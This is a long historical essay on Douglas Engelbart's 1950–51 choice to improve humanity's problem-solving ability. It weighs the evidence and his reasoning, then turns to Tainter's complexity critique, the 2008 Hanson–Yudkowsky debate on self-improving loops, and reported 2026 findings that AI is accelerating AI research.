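# Douglas Engelbart's 1950–51 decision to raise humanity's ability to solve complex, urgent problems

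## What happened in 1950–51 and how we know it

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American electrical engineer who worked out much of how people now use computers, mostly in the 1960s. His laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California, built the first computer mouse. In December 1968 he demonstrated a working system with linked documents, on-screen editing and video calls to about a thousand people at a conference in San Francisco. All of this grew out of a decision he made in the winter of 1950–51, when he was 25 or 26 and had never seen a working computer. He decided to spend his career improving people's ability to deal with problems that he saw growing more complex and urgent.

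Engelbart grew up in and near Portland, Oregon, during the Depression. His father, who sold and repaired radios, died when Engelbart was nine. The family lived on a one-acre plot outside the city, and he told Landau and Clegg (*The Engelbart Hypothesis*, 2009) that he got up at half past five to milk the cow and light the stoves before school. At Oregon State College he chose electrical engineering, partly because he had heard rumors of a secret technology called radar. The Navy drafted him after two years and trained him to maintain radar, radio and sonar sets. His ship was leaving San Francisco when news came that Japan had surrendered, so he spent his year in the Philippines in peacetime.

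Engelbart finished his degree in 1948 and took a job in Mountain View, California, at the Ames laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA. His section installed and maintained electrical equipment for the wind tunnels and built odd pieces to order. He later said that nobody with a burning ambition to create something would have picked the job. He made that remark in *Douglas Engelbart*, the fullest interview on these years, which Lowood and Adams (1986) recorded for Stanford. He also told them that at Ames in 1950, "computer" meant an underpaid woman with a hand calculator.

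### From the engagement to Berkeley

Engelbart was shy, and a colleague talked him into folk dancing as a way to meet women. He met his future wife at a dance, and they got engaged in December 1950. Driving to work one morning soon afterwards, he noticed that none of the day's tasks excited him, and nothing else that week did either. By the time he reached the laboratory, he had realized, to his embarrassment, that he had no goals left. He had grown up in the Depression hoping for an education, a steady job and a marriage, and he was about to have all three.

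Engelbart told Lowood and Adams that the drive was on 10 or 11 December 1950. He told Landau and Clegg that it was on a Monday and that he had got engaged the Saturday before. The 11th was a Monday, so the two accounts are consistent. If both are right, the couple got engaged on the 9th.

Rheingold (1985), in a popular history of computing, adds that Engelbart worked out on the road that he had about five and a half million working minutes left. The figure is sensible, since at forty hours a week and fifty weeks a year it comes to just under 46 years, which would have taken him to about age 71.

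That evening he started looking for a professional goal, and he kept looking for months. His fiancée lived too far away to see except at weekends, so he wrote to her every day and spent the rest of each evening on the question. He decided early on that the work had to pay enough to live on and that, beyond that, he would try to do as much good for mankind as he could. He considered joining various crusades and retraining as an economist or a teacher. He came to think that problems were becoming complex and urgent faster than people were learning to cope, and that improving people's ability to cope would help with all of them.

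Almost immediately afterward, Engelbart pictured himself at a large cathode-ray screen on which a computer drew text and symbols as he worked, with colleagues at other screens connected to the same machine. He had only read about computers, but he had serviced radar sets, and he reasoned that a machine able to punch cards or print on paper could also write on a screen.

Engelbart then looked for a university with a computer. He applied to Stanford and Berkeley, and both accepted him. Berkeley was building a machine called CALDIC, with Navy money, under the engineering professor Paul Morton, and Stanford had nothing similar. Engelbart went to hear Morton speak at an engineering society and asked him afterwards whether there was room for one more. He left NACA in 1951 and enrolled at Berkeley. He recalled first seeing a working computer in about 1953, in Los Angeles.

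### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this rests on Engelbart's memory, and he described it in detail only some 35 years or more after the event. Rheingold's book came out in 1985. Engelbart gave his own version in *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop* at a conference on the history of workstations in January 1986, and the Stanford interview followed that December. *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (Eklund, 1994) recorded another for the Smithsonian Institution, and Landau and Clegg published their conversations with him when he was 84. One much earlier account, *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (Engelbart, 1962), contains only two sentences on the decision.

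| Account | Years after | Engagement and drive | The decision | How fast the screen idea came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart, letter, May 1962 | 11 | Not mentioned | 1951 | Not mentioned |
| Rheingold, 1985 | 34 | The Monday after the engagement, December 1950 | After several months of searching | About half an hour |
| Engelbart, conference paper, January 1986 | 35 | Not mentioned | Early 1951 | A flash, filled out within a few days |
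| Lowood and Adams, December 1986 | 36 | 10 or 11 December 1950 | No date given | Within an hour, the rest within hours |
| Eklund, May 1994 | 43 | Engaged December 1950 | February or March 1951 | No time given |
| Landau and Clegg, 2009 | 58 | A Monday in December 1950, engaged that Saturday | "Early spring of 1950", after two or three months | Very quickly |

Engelbart's accounts agree on the outline. Whenever he mentions his engagement, it is what started him thinking. He then searched for some months before suddenly reaching a conclusion about complexity and urgency, along with the idea of using a screen. Most of the differences are small. "Early spring of 1950" must be a mistake for 1951, since the same passage puts the drive in December 1950. Spring 1951 and "February or March" barely conflict. Engelbart told Eklund both that the search took three or four months and that he had committed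 himself by February or March. Counting from 11 December, only about the middle of March fits both statements. The evidence seems to justify no date more precise than "early 1951."

It is harder to establish how quickly the idea came to Engelbart. The accounts can be reconciled if the first image came within the hour and the details (documents mixing text and drawings, people working together at linked screens) followed over hours or days. But he also told Lowood and Adams that the drive to work had lasted half an hour, so he may have mistakenly applied one remembered half-hour to both events. Such mix-ups happen, especially in stories people have told many times.

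Other people's retellings add to the confusion about the dates. *A Lifetime Pursuit*, by his daughter Christina Engelbart, puts the engagement in 1951, while another page from the Doug Engelbart Institute, which she has directed, says he was newly engaged in 1950. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future*, by a colleague of his later years, combines the events into one epiphany in the spring of 1951, when he "had just gotten engaged". The same article dates the famous demonstration to 8 December 1968, a day early. Engelbart's own date for the engagement, December 1950, is the better one because he gave it repeatedly, once almost to the day.

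The accounts all go back to Engelbart, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. By 1986 people were sitting at screens much like the one he described, and he was addressing a conference on that subject. After three decades of building toward that picture, he might well also have remembered it as sharper and earlier than it was.

The 1962 letter matters because Engelbart wrote it before he had the laboratory, the mouse or any reputation to protect. He says that he worked for NACA until 1951, "when I got fed up with my goalless role", that he then formulated the goal his current program was pursuing, and that he went to Berkeley afterwards. By 1962, then, his story already included the lack of goals, the year and the link between the decision and his later work. The letter does not confirm the drive, the engagement, the months of searching or the vision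 of the screen.

His papers from the 1950s give his account some indirect support. MouseSite's *Engelbart Finding Aid*, which covers the early boxes of his archive at Stanford, lists folders of notes on CALDIC from 1951, notes from a 1954 lecture by the logician Alfred Tarski, and 1954 newsletters from a society for social responsibility in science. The Tarski notes fit his recollection that he swapped advanced mathematics for courses in logic, hoping that computers could help people reason. The newsletters are an unusual find among an engineer's notes on magnetic storage. These are only folder titles, but they are consistent with the decision he described. No title listed for boxes 1 to 14 suggests a record of the decision itself. His surviving lab notebooks begin in 1958, according to notes that Christina Engelbart posted on the annotation service Hypothesis. If the daily letters to his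 fiancée survive, they would be the obvious place to look.

Thierry Bardini's *Bootstrapping* (2000), the main scholarly history of Engelbart's work, doesn't appear to add evidence from the time. The Computer Boys' *On Douglas Engelbart and “Bootstrapping”*, a review of the book, quotes its account of the episode, including the aim of "maximizing how much good I could do for mankind". The phrase differs by one word from what Engelbart told Lowood and Adams in 1986, so Bardini probably relied on that interview or a very similar one. The review mentions no document from the 1950s.

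The goal appears in writing about ten years after the decision. MouseSite's *Engelbart Papers* summarizes a proposal to the Air Force of 13 December 1960, for a study of what limits people in meeting society's need for problem solving "in its most general sense". Complexity and urgency appear together a year later in *Program On Human Effectiveness* (Engelbart, 1961), a proposal with a final date of 12 December 1961. It opens by stating that human beings face "ever more complex and urgent problems", and is the earliest document found so far that contains both words. The surviving records don't show whether Engelbart thought of the goal in those terms in 1951, or found the phrase while writing proposals and then came to remember 1951 that way.

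### What Vannevar Bush's article contributed

Many retellings start with Vannevar Bush's article "As We May Think," published in *The Atlantic Monthly* in July 1945. Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, argued that scientists were producing knowledge faster than anyone could find their way through it. He imagined a desk-sized machine, the memex, that would store a person's books and papers on microfilm and let the reader link them. Engelbart came across the article that autumn on the island of Leyte, in a Red Cross library housed in a bamboo hut on stilts. He probably read the reprint in *Life*. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The MIT/Brown Vannevar Bush Symposium* says so, and Engelbart thought so in 1986.

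The article thrilled him, and he remembered telling people about it. Some writers trace his decision directly to it. A Computer History Museum retelling describes his epiphany as the thought that a digital computer might replace Bush's microfilm, and Rheingold writes that he was "infected" by the idea in 1945 and incubated it until 1950.

Engelbart doesn't seem to have spent those five years incubating Bush's ideas. When Lowood asked whether he had read Bush with a problem in mind or was just picking things up, he answered, "I was still the naive drifter." Back at college he specialized in electric power instead of electronics, a choice he doubted he would have made if he had had any great aim. In his senior year he gave a seminar talk on one of the early computers and found it fairly interesting, but did not see a career in it. Then he went to work on wind tunnels. He told Landau and Clegg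 that he saw how Bush's ideas fitted his own only after he had made his commitment, and the Institute finds no trace of the article in his work until 1959 or 1960. In a July 2022 note on Hypothesis, Christina Engelbart calls it a "common myth" that the article led to his vision.

The evidence that Bush's article influenced Engelbart also comes from Engelbart. Rheingold quotes him describing his first sketches as things one might do with a system like Bush's. In his 1962 letter to Bush, Engelbart wrote that the article had "probably influenced me quite basically". He explained that he had rediscovered it about three years before and was startled to see how closely he had followed its line. He was asking an eminent man for permission to quote him at length, so some courtesy is to be expected. Still, his guess about an influence he hadn't noticed at the time is reasonable.

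If Bush influenced Engelbart, he more likely shaped the machine Engelbart imagined than the goal he chose. A reader of "As We May Think" could learn from it that a device might help people think, and Engelbart may well have had that idea in mind when he pictured his screen, though he credited the screen itself to radar. Nothing in his accounts connects the article with the drive to work, or with the months he then spent asking what would do the most good.

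## The reasoning behind the decision, step by step

Engelbart explained his reasoning most fully to Lowood and Adams, and more briefly in the conference paper he presented earlier the same year. The two accounts are consistent.

### Why he didn't join a crusade

Engelbart was earning about $3,000 a year and had little idea what he would do with more, so he required only a livable income and otherwise aimed to do the most good he could. Pay beyond that therefore didn't count in a job's favor. He also couldn't settle for the first job that did some good, because another might do more.

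Engelbart next considered joining a good cause. He called such causes crusades, meaning organized efforts for the public good that have no product to sell and no ready source of money. He accepted that "a soldier in somebody else's crusade" does some good, but he didn't think a soldier could be satisfied that he was doing the most he could. For that, he thought he would have to help lead the crusade, which meant knowing the field well enough to help set its direction. The fields that came to mind were economics and sociology, but he was almost 26 and would be competing with people who had picked those subjects at 18. Even if he caught up, he saw no reason to expect to contribute anything unusual.

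This step is weaker than he made it sound. A good engineer in a well-run malaria program might easily do more than the founder of a program that fails, and Engelbart was about to argue that most crusades fail. But he was right to worry about starting late. When he did go back to school, he studied computing, where hardly anyone had an eight-year head start.

He then asked how a crusade might turn out. He remembered reading about people who went into a tropical area and got rid of malaria. The population grew quickly, people neglected the land, and the soil eroded. Soon they were going hungry again as the land produced less and less. Engelbart named no place, and real cases are probably messier, but he needed the story only to show that a campaign can achieve its goal and still not leave people better off.

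A crusade's value therefore depended on the chance that it would reach its goal and the chance that reaching the goal would do good on balance. Engelbart thought both were low. The organizers have to persuade enough people to share an unusual aim, raise money without selling anything, and find good recruits. Recruiting is hard because nobody has years of experience in a new crusade, whereas a company can hire a head of production who has done the job for years. And if the organizers do bring about a sweeping change, he wrote in the paper, the side effects might be "bad enough to make you wish you hadn't tried."

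Engelbart gave no figures, but made-up ones show how discouraging the odds are. Suppose a crusade has a one-in-three chance of reaching its goal, and a crusade that reaches its goal has a one-in-three chance of doing the good its founders hoped for. Then only one crusade in nine does that good. Another two in nine reach their goal but do no good on balance, and if some of those do serious harm, the average crusade could do more harm than good.

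### What the causes had in common

Engelbart came to see complexity as the reason both chances were low. Problems, and the means of solving them, had so many interacting parts and side effects that people could neither organize a good response nor predict what it would do. Many problems were also becoming more urgent, because less time was left to solve them before they did serious harm. If people were falling behind on both complexity and urgency, the most basic contribution he could make was to improve their ability to understand, decide and act, alone and in organizations.

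The made-up figures show why this appealed to him. If greater capability raised each chance from one in three to one in two, the share of crusades that did the good their founders hoped for would rise from one in nine to one in four. The improvement would also apply to every cause, including those nobody had thought of yet. He later told a colleague, who quoted him in Smithsonian Magazine, that such a contribution would be "universally helpful."

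In later retellings, Engelbart put more weight on catastrophe. He told Eklund in 1994 that if people's ability to cope didn't keep up with complexity and urgency, the result could only be "a higher and higher probability of global disaster." In Electronic Design's *Douglas C. Engelbart*, he recalled that he looked through a library for big goals, such as draining malarial swamps or feeding the hungry, and was struck by how hard it was to find anything. He then decided to look for something more general. In the same account, he mentioned extinction as a possible result of leaving the world's big problems unsolved.

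One can object that helping every cause a little isn't obviously better than helping one cause a lot. Which is better depends on how much one person can add to general capability, and Engelbart had no way of estimating that. His new goal also met his own definition of a crusade. It had no product, no source of money and no experienced recruits, so he should have expected it to fail for the reasons he had just listed.

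He had a partial answer to the second point. He told Eklund that commercial and military interest in computers was already so strong that he could count on a lot of development. Other people would pay for the machines, and he would only have to persuade them to use the machines differently, though this turned out to be hard. His goal also had an advantage over malaria control in dealing with side effects, because people who understand complicated situations better are more likely to notice when their own plans are going wrong. This advantage assumes that they mostly use the extra capability well.

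### Three flashes and a screen

In the paper, Engelbart divided the moment of decision into three "flashes":

- The difficulty of mankind's problems was growing faster than people's ability to cope.
- Improving that ability would be a good field for a young person who wanted to make the most difference.
- He saw himself at a large screen, working in ways that kept evolving in front of him.

Between the second and the third, he wondered what an electrical engineer could do about this, and considered retraining as an educator, a research psychologist or a legislator. He decided against retraining when he pictured the screen, because it gave him a way to pursue the goal with skills he already had.

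Engelbart could picture this easily because he had maintained radar. About sixty times a second, a radar set sent out a pulse, timed the echoes and displayed them. He had once written to his brother that almost as much went on in each sixtieth of a second as in a factory all day. The operator turned a crank to move an ellipse around the screen and read off how far away things were. So Engelbart already knew that a machine could draw on a screen and respond as its operator turned the controls. He reasoned that engineers could also connect any knob, lever or button to a computer, and he assumed that people would develop new skills and new ways of thinking once they had such machines.

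Engelbart's choice of computer screens as the means to his goal is the least argued part of the story. Schools, better-run governments and better meetings might all raise capability, and neither account describes him comparing them with computers. He had spent months on the goal and, by his own account, about an hour on the means. The argument for his choice is that very few people were pursuing it. Computer builders at the time cared about numerical calculation, so an engineer who wanted to use computers to help people think could make more difference than in a crowded field.

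### Difficulty as complexity times urgency

Engelbart's paper also contains a small piece of mathematics. If one invented a measure of complexity and a measure of urgency, he wrote, their product would be a fair measure of how hard mankind would find a given problem:

difficulty = complexity × urgency

Engelbart put no numbers into this argument, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose complexity, urgency and capability each grow 3% a year. Difficulty, the product of complexity and urgency, then grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.03 = 1.0609, or about 6.1% a year. It doubles in about 12 years, whereas capability takes about 23.

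| Year | Complexity | Urgency | Difficulty | Capability | Difficulty ÷ capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.03 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 24 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 4.13 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 48 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 17.08 | 4.13 | 4.13 |

After 24 years, people are twice as capable and their problems are four times as difficult, so they are about half as able to cope as when they started. This happens even though capability has grown as fast as complexity and as fast as urgency. To keep up with their combined growth, capability would have to grow by about 6.1% a year.

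Engelbart didn't explain why he multiplied complexity by urgency, but doing so makes sense if complexity is the amount of work needed to understand and solve a problem, and urgency is one divided by the years left. The product is then the amount of work people must do each year. A problem that takes 120 units of work requires 12 units a year if they have ten years, and 24 if they have five. If capability is the amount of work they can do in a year, comparing difficulty with capability shows whether they can finish in time.

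### How well the premises hold up

Nobody had measured the complexity or urgency of humanity's problems in 1951, and nobody has since. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes exponential growth in both as an assumption behind Engelbart's work. He opens his 1962 report on augmenting human intellect, quoted in Hidden Heroes' *A Machine for Thinking*, by writing that man's population and gross product are growing considerably, "but the complexity of his problems grows still faster." Statisticians measure population and output, but Engelbart had no comparable data for complexity.

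A trend can sometimes be clear even without a unit to measure it. In the early 1950s a nuclear attack on the United States would have come by bomber, which took hours. By the 1960s it could come by missile in about half an hour. This clearly made the nuclear threat more urgent, and it was a problem Engelbart cared about. Rheingold reports that after Hiroshima, Engelbart wondered whether the inventiveness behind the bomb could help prevent such destruction. But one problem doesn't establish a general trend. People were also getting better at many things, and lifespans had been rising for generations. Ordinary life could improve while the chance of a disaster grew, and Engelbart's accounts offer little evidence about the overall balance.

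The result also depends on the choice to multiply complexity by urgency. If difficulty were their average instead, it would grow 3% a year in the example, as fast as capability, and there would be no gap. Multiplying reflects the fact that a problem is serious trouble only when it is both complicated and urgent, but other formulas would reflect that too.

The best reply is that Engelbart's argument works without the formula whenever difficulty grows faster than capability, by any amount and for any reason. Even with the average, if capability grew 2% a year instead of 3%, difficulty would be about 26% further ahead after 24 years. When Engelbart explained his reasoning to Eklund in 1994, he left out the multiplication and said only that coping wasn't increasing as fast as complexity and urgency. If the gap weren't widening at all, raising capability would still help every cause, though it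 would be less pressing.

Engelbart may have chosen the goal because it suited him, since people who search for the best thing to do often conclude that it is something they already wanted to do. Rheingold writes that he was looking for a cause that wouldn't require him to redo his engineering education or move far from home. Engelbart told Lowood and Adams that a goal that used his training would be very valuable, although he didn't think more engineering was what the world needed most. A few months later he settled on a goal that required a computer and the skills of a radar engineer.

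Personal fit is a legitimate consideration, because how much good someone does depends on what he can add as well as on how important the cause is. The order of the flashes also suggests that Engelbart didn't choose the goal to suit his skills. He remembered choosing it before he could see what an engineer would do about it, though he was recalling this 35 years later. What he gave up is better evidence. Rheingold reports that after Engelbart's doctorate, the electronics company Hewlett-Packard offered him a deal to develop his ideas. Driving home, he stopped at a phone booth to check that the company planned to go into digital computers. It didn't, so he called the deal off. A man who mainly wanted congenial engineering work would have taken it. This shows that he was sincere, though he could still have overrated computers.

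### When solutions add to the problem

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter's work on ancient societies suggests a deeper objection. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, meaning that they add specialists, layers of administration, rules and information. Engelbart's complexity is a feature of the problem rather than the society, but the two are connected, because a society with more parts has more places for the next solution to cause side effects.

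Tainter argues that each addition takes resources to maintain, and that people use the easiest and most effective solutions first. Later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually most of a society's effort goes into keeping what it has, and a crisis it would once have survived can bring it down. His main example is the late Roman Empire. After the crises of the third century, its rulers doubled the army, enlarged the bureaucracy and raised taxes to hold territory Rome already had. Taxes rose so high that peasants abandoned their land.

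He found the same pattern in modern institutions. Between 1914 and 1967, the British navy shrank from 542 capital ships to 114, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 4,366 to 33,574. The United States spent 3.3% of its national product on health care in 1930, when life expectancy was 59.7 years, and 10.5% in 1982, when it was 74.5. That is about 18 years of life expectancy per percentage point in 1930 and about 7 in 1982. The comparison is crude, since people would live for some decades with no medicine at all, but it is hard to dispute that the early gains were cheaper.

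Tainter's argument supports Engelbart's belief that people were falling behind, but it also casts doubt on his remedy, because computers are another solution that needs specialists, training and upkeep. In the earlier example, the gap between difficulty and capability widens by 3% a year. Suppose new tools raise capability's growth from 3% to 5%, but also raise complexity's growth from 3% to 4%. The gap still widens by about 2% a year. If the tools raise complexity's growth to 5% as well, the gap widens as fast as it did without them.

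People could reduce complexity instead, but Tainter (2006) calls such simplification truly rare. *Social complexity and sustainability* describes a case where it worked. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire had lost its richest provinces and could not pay its soldiers, so it gave them land in return for service and cut back its administration. It recovered, and after 840 it nearly doubled in size. In the 1988 book, Tainter argued that modern states can't choose to simplify, because a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals, much as if it had disarmed alone. If he is right about that, raising capability is one of the few options left.

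It is harder to say whether computers raise it by enough. In 1988 Tainter conceded that microprocessors might be an exception to the general decline, though he expected information technology to run into diminishing returns too. He and his colleagues later examined three million patents and, according to Utah State University, found that research teams had grown dramatically since the mid-1970s and that patents per inventor had fallen steeply. Computers spread through research during those decades, so the result counts against the hope that better tools would reverse the trend. The tools may still have helped, because the decline might have been worse without them. Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention.

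The Niskanen Center's *The Possible Relevance of Joseph Tainter* points out that his model depends heavily on premodern conditions. Ancient states could get new wealth mainly by conquest, whereas a modern society may find a new source of energy and postpone collapse. Tainter wrote in 1988 that it was hard to know whether industrial society had reached the point of declining returns.

Tainter's 2006 article also contains the best reply on Engelbart's behalf. He wrote that people keep adding complexity because it usually works, and that occasionally a change brings increasing returns. For example, steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper and more steam engines worth building. Tainter thought such changes were rare and their benefits temporary, but he counted the Information Revolution among them.

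## The plan that followed, and whether its gains could compound

Ten years after the decision, Engelbart had a doctorate, a job at the Stanford Research Institute and a small Air Force grant, and he was asking for a lot more money. In his 1961 proposal, he ranked the research alongside harnessing fusion, exploring space and conquering cancer in social importance. He wanted eight to ten professionals and a computer that would respond immediately to its user. The equipment would cost $300,000 to $500,000, and yearly spending would reach $400,000 to $600,000 within three years.

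### Redesigning tools and habits together

Engelbart started from the observation that people rarely solve hard problems by bare thinking. They rely on aids that their culture has handed down, and he sorted these into four kinds:

- **Artifacts** are physical tools, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- **Language** is the set of concepts a person uses to picture the world, with the symbols for them.
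- **Methodology** is the procedures and strategies by which a person organizes work.
- **Training** is the practice a person needs before the other three are of any use.

He treated a trained person and all these aids as one system, and he wanted to make that system more capable. By his definition, it had improved if the person could solve a problem that used to be too hard, solve an old one faster, or find a better solution in the same time.

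In his October 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart imagined a special typewriter to show why the parts belong together. The writer passes a pen-like reader over a line of an old draft, and the machine retypes it. At first this only saves typing. But once rearranging a draft is easy, the writer can put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later. He can then keep more elaborate notes, which make more elaborate ways of working practical. A new tool makes new methods worth learning, and those methods create a use for further tools.

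Engelbart expected the market to go through these steps slowly, because people change their habits gradually and manufacturers wait for demand. A research team that changed tools and habits together could go much faster. He also tried the idea in reverse by tying a brick to a pencil to "de-augment" the person writing with it, and *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) includes the results.

### Bootstrapping

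Engelbart had to choose whom to help first, and he thought computer programmers were the natural candidates for the first practical application. He also wanted to start with problems whose solutions would make his own research more effective. Since much of that research was programming, the two choices fitted together. He later called the strategy bootstrapping, and it works as a loop:

1. The team builds a tool, such as a program for editing text on a screen.
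2. Its members use the tool every day to write programs, plans and reports.
3. They find out what is wrong with it, and change both the tool and the way they work.
4. They build the next tool faster than they could have built it before, or build one that was previously beyond them.

Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, a history of Engelbart's group, point out that the plan had practical advantages: the team always had something to show its military sponsors, and it could start work before anyone understood how thinking works. Builders who use their own tools also find the faults quickly, so the first three steps would be worth taking even if the gains didn't compound. Gains compound only if the fourth step happens in every cycle.

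The strategy also risks leaving a team with tools that suit only itself. Engelbart's group kept a permanent, indexed record of its documents and messages, called the Journal, which collected more than 30,000 entries in five years. Bardini and Friedewald write that neither the Journal nor the group's mail system caught on elsewhere. Other users of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, used simpler and less powerful mail programs.

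### What became of the laboratory

Money from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, arrived in 1963, and NASA's support saved the project after an unproductive first year. In his 1986 paper, Engelbart put the staff at about 18 in 1969 and about 45 in 1976. Bardini and Friedewald put it at about 30 in 1969, so the two counts probably include different people.

The staff grew even as support for research faded. From 1974 the sponsors increasingly paid for services to other organizations and for work toward goals that other people had set. Engelbart wrote that his own line of research "virtually stopped." In 1977 the institute transferred the system to Tymshare, a Cupertino company that sold it as part of an office automation service.

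The laboratory had also lost several of the people who built the original system, who left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto. Engelbart's theory required people to change along with their tools, but changing the people proved much harder. In 1972 he tried to redesign how the staff worked together by dividing everyone into four groups, each with a compulsory weekly meeting of at least two hours. According to Bardini and Friedewald, this set off a crisis.

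### The dispute of November 2008

Engelbart's name entered the debate about AI risk in November 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about recursive self-improvement, a process in which each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve itself so fast that it would far outpace the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it. He described an imaginary firm, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can more or less take over the world. He said Engelbart had come closest to trying such a plan, but had never suggested his team could take over anything.

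Hanson (2008) wrote in *Friendly Teams* that Engelbart had understood what computer tools would look like long before most people, and had led a skilled team that built them. Yet the team displaced almost nothing, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought showing Engelbart modern software would hardly have helped, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, anyone should expect more from a small team of AIs, or from a single one.

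Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, and used made-up numbers to show how a large gain can shrink on its way round.

Some of the expected gain disappears because the tool helps with less of the work than its inventor thinks. Suppose Engelbart believes that a writer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week retyping and rearranging, and that a new editor saves two-thirds of that time. The week's work now takes 33 hours and 20 minutes, a 20% gain in output per hour. If retyping really takes only one hour, the editor saves 40 minutes and the gain is 1.7%. In Yudkowsky's simpler version, overestimating the visible labor tenfold means that an expected 20% gain becomes 2%. The rest of the work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the writer's brain does without help from a text editor.

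More of the gain is lost because a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If a laboratory creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive adds 50% of 1%, or 0.5%, to that progress. This part of the argument fits the facts well, because Engelbart's group ran its software on commercial computers and could do little to speed up the companies that made them.

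Finally, each gain may trigger a smaller one. A 50% boost might help the team find another 10%, and that might lead to another 1%, after which the process more or less stops. Together the gains come to 1.50 × 1.10 × 1.01 = 1.67, or about 67%, so a staff of 45 would be doing the work of 75. Yudkowsky imagined an outside world with a thousand times as many brains, which would be 45,000 people.

### When improvements die out

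Yudkowsky described this with k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers. Here it is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement triggers. In his example, a 50% improvement leads to a further 10%, which leads to a further 1%, so k is 0.2 at first and then 0.1.

If k stays constant and is below 1, the gains add up to the first gain divided by (1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. The table counts an initial improvement of one unit as the first round and adds each later gain to it.

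| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

A loop can therefore be real and still end. One of Yudkowsky's examples was an optimizing compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into fast machine code. Running it on its own code may make it 50% faster. But it still makes the same improvements to any code it is given, so running it on itself again makes it no faster.

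His answer to Hanson's question was that an AI could be different because it might improve the thinking itself, and could take over more and more of the work that would otherwise need thousands of engineers.

### How much Engelbart's case can prove

Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper, and his reading was only partly fair. Engelbart recognized in the 1962 report that people do much of their processing unconsciously, so Yudkowsky was wrong to think that Engelbart had placed most of intelligence in the symbols people can see themselves handling. But the 1961 proposal rests on the hypothesis that better control of symbols on a screen would change a person's whole structure of concepts and methods, and Yudkowsky was right to doubt that the effect would be so large.

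The case is also a poor experiment, because the research money ran out, important people left, and nobody seems to have measured whether the team's existing tools helped it build new ones faster. A k far above 1 would probably have been noticeable before 1974. A k of 0.2 is much harder to distinguish from 0.9, since a laboratory with either would still have depended on its sponsors.

Yudkowsky could also misjudge how strong such loops were. Shortly afterwards he guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling of chip performance might take 19 months instead of 18. A reader who had worked at Intel replied that chip design time depended closely on computing power because the engineers relied on computationally intensive simulations, and Yudkowsky said he hadn't known this.

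Other readers argued that Yudkowsky was looking for the loop in the wrong place, because the whole world now uses computers to design computers and Engelbart's idea had therefore succeeded everywhere at once. Yudkowsky partly agreed, noting that the mouse had spread worldwide. But he considered this a broad, slow process that had merged into ordinary economic growth and gave no small group the power to advance much faster than everyone else.

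### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2008 nobody could test Yudkowsky's answer, because no AI could do useful research on AI. By 2026 there was a good deal of evidence, much of it from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the models of early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source programmers, but newer ones sped programmers up.

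METR then spent 11 weeks investigating the AI company Anthropic, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

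If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the software uses it. If only software sped up, it must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
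2. Software progress needs labor and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so it takes 4 times the labor to double progress and 9 times to triple it.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labor as time goes on. Cotra's very uncertain guess is a tenfold boost.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelvefold. Both figures far exceed the 50% in Yudkowsky's illustration. But in this calculation a tenfold boost to labor only doubles progress, because labor is one input among several. Yudkowsky described the same kind of loss in Engelbart's laboratory.

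There are two good objections to giving AI most of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers got faster would also buy them more computing power for experiments. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labor alone raises progress by 46%, and doubling both labor and compute doubles it. Once he allows for the extra compute, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

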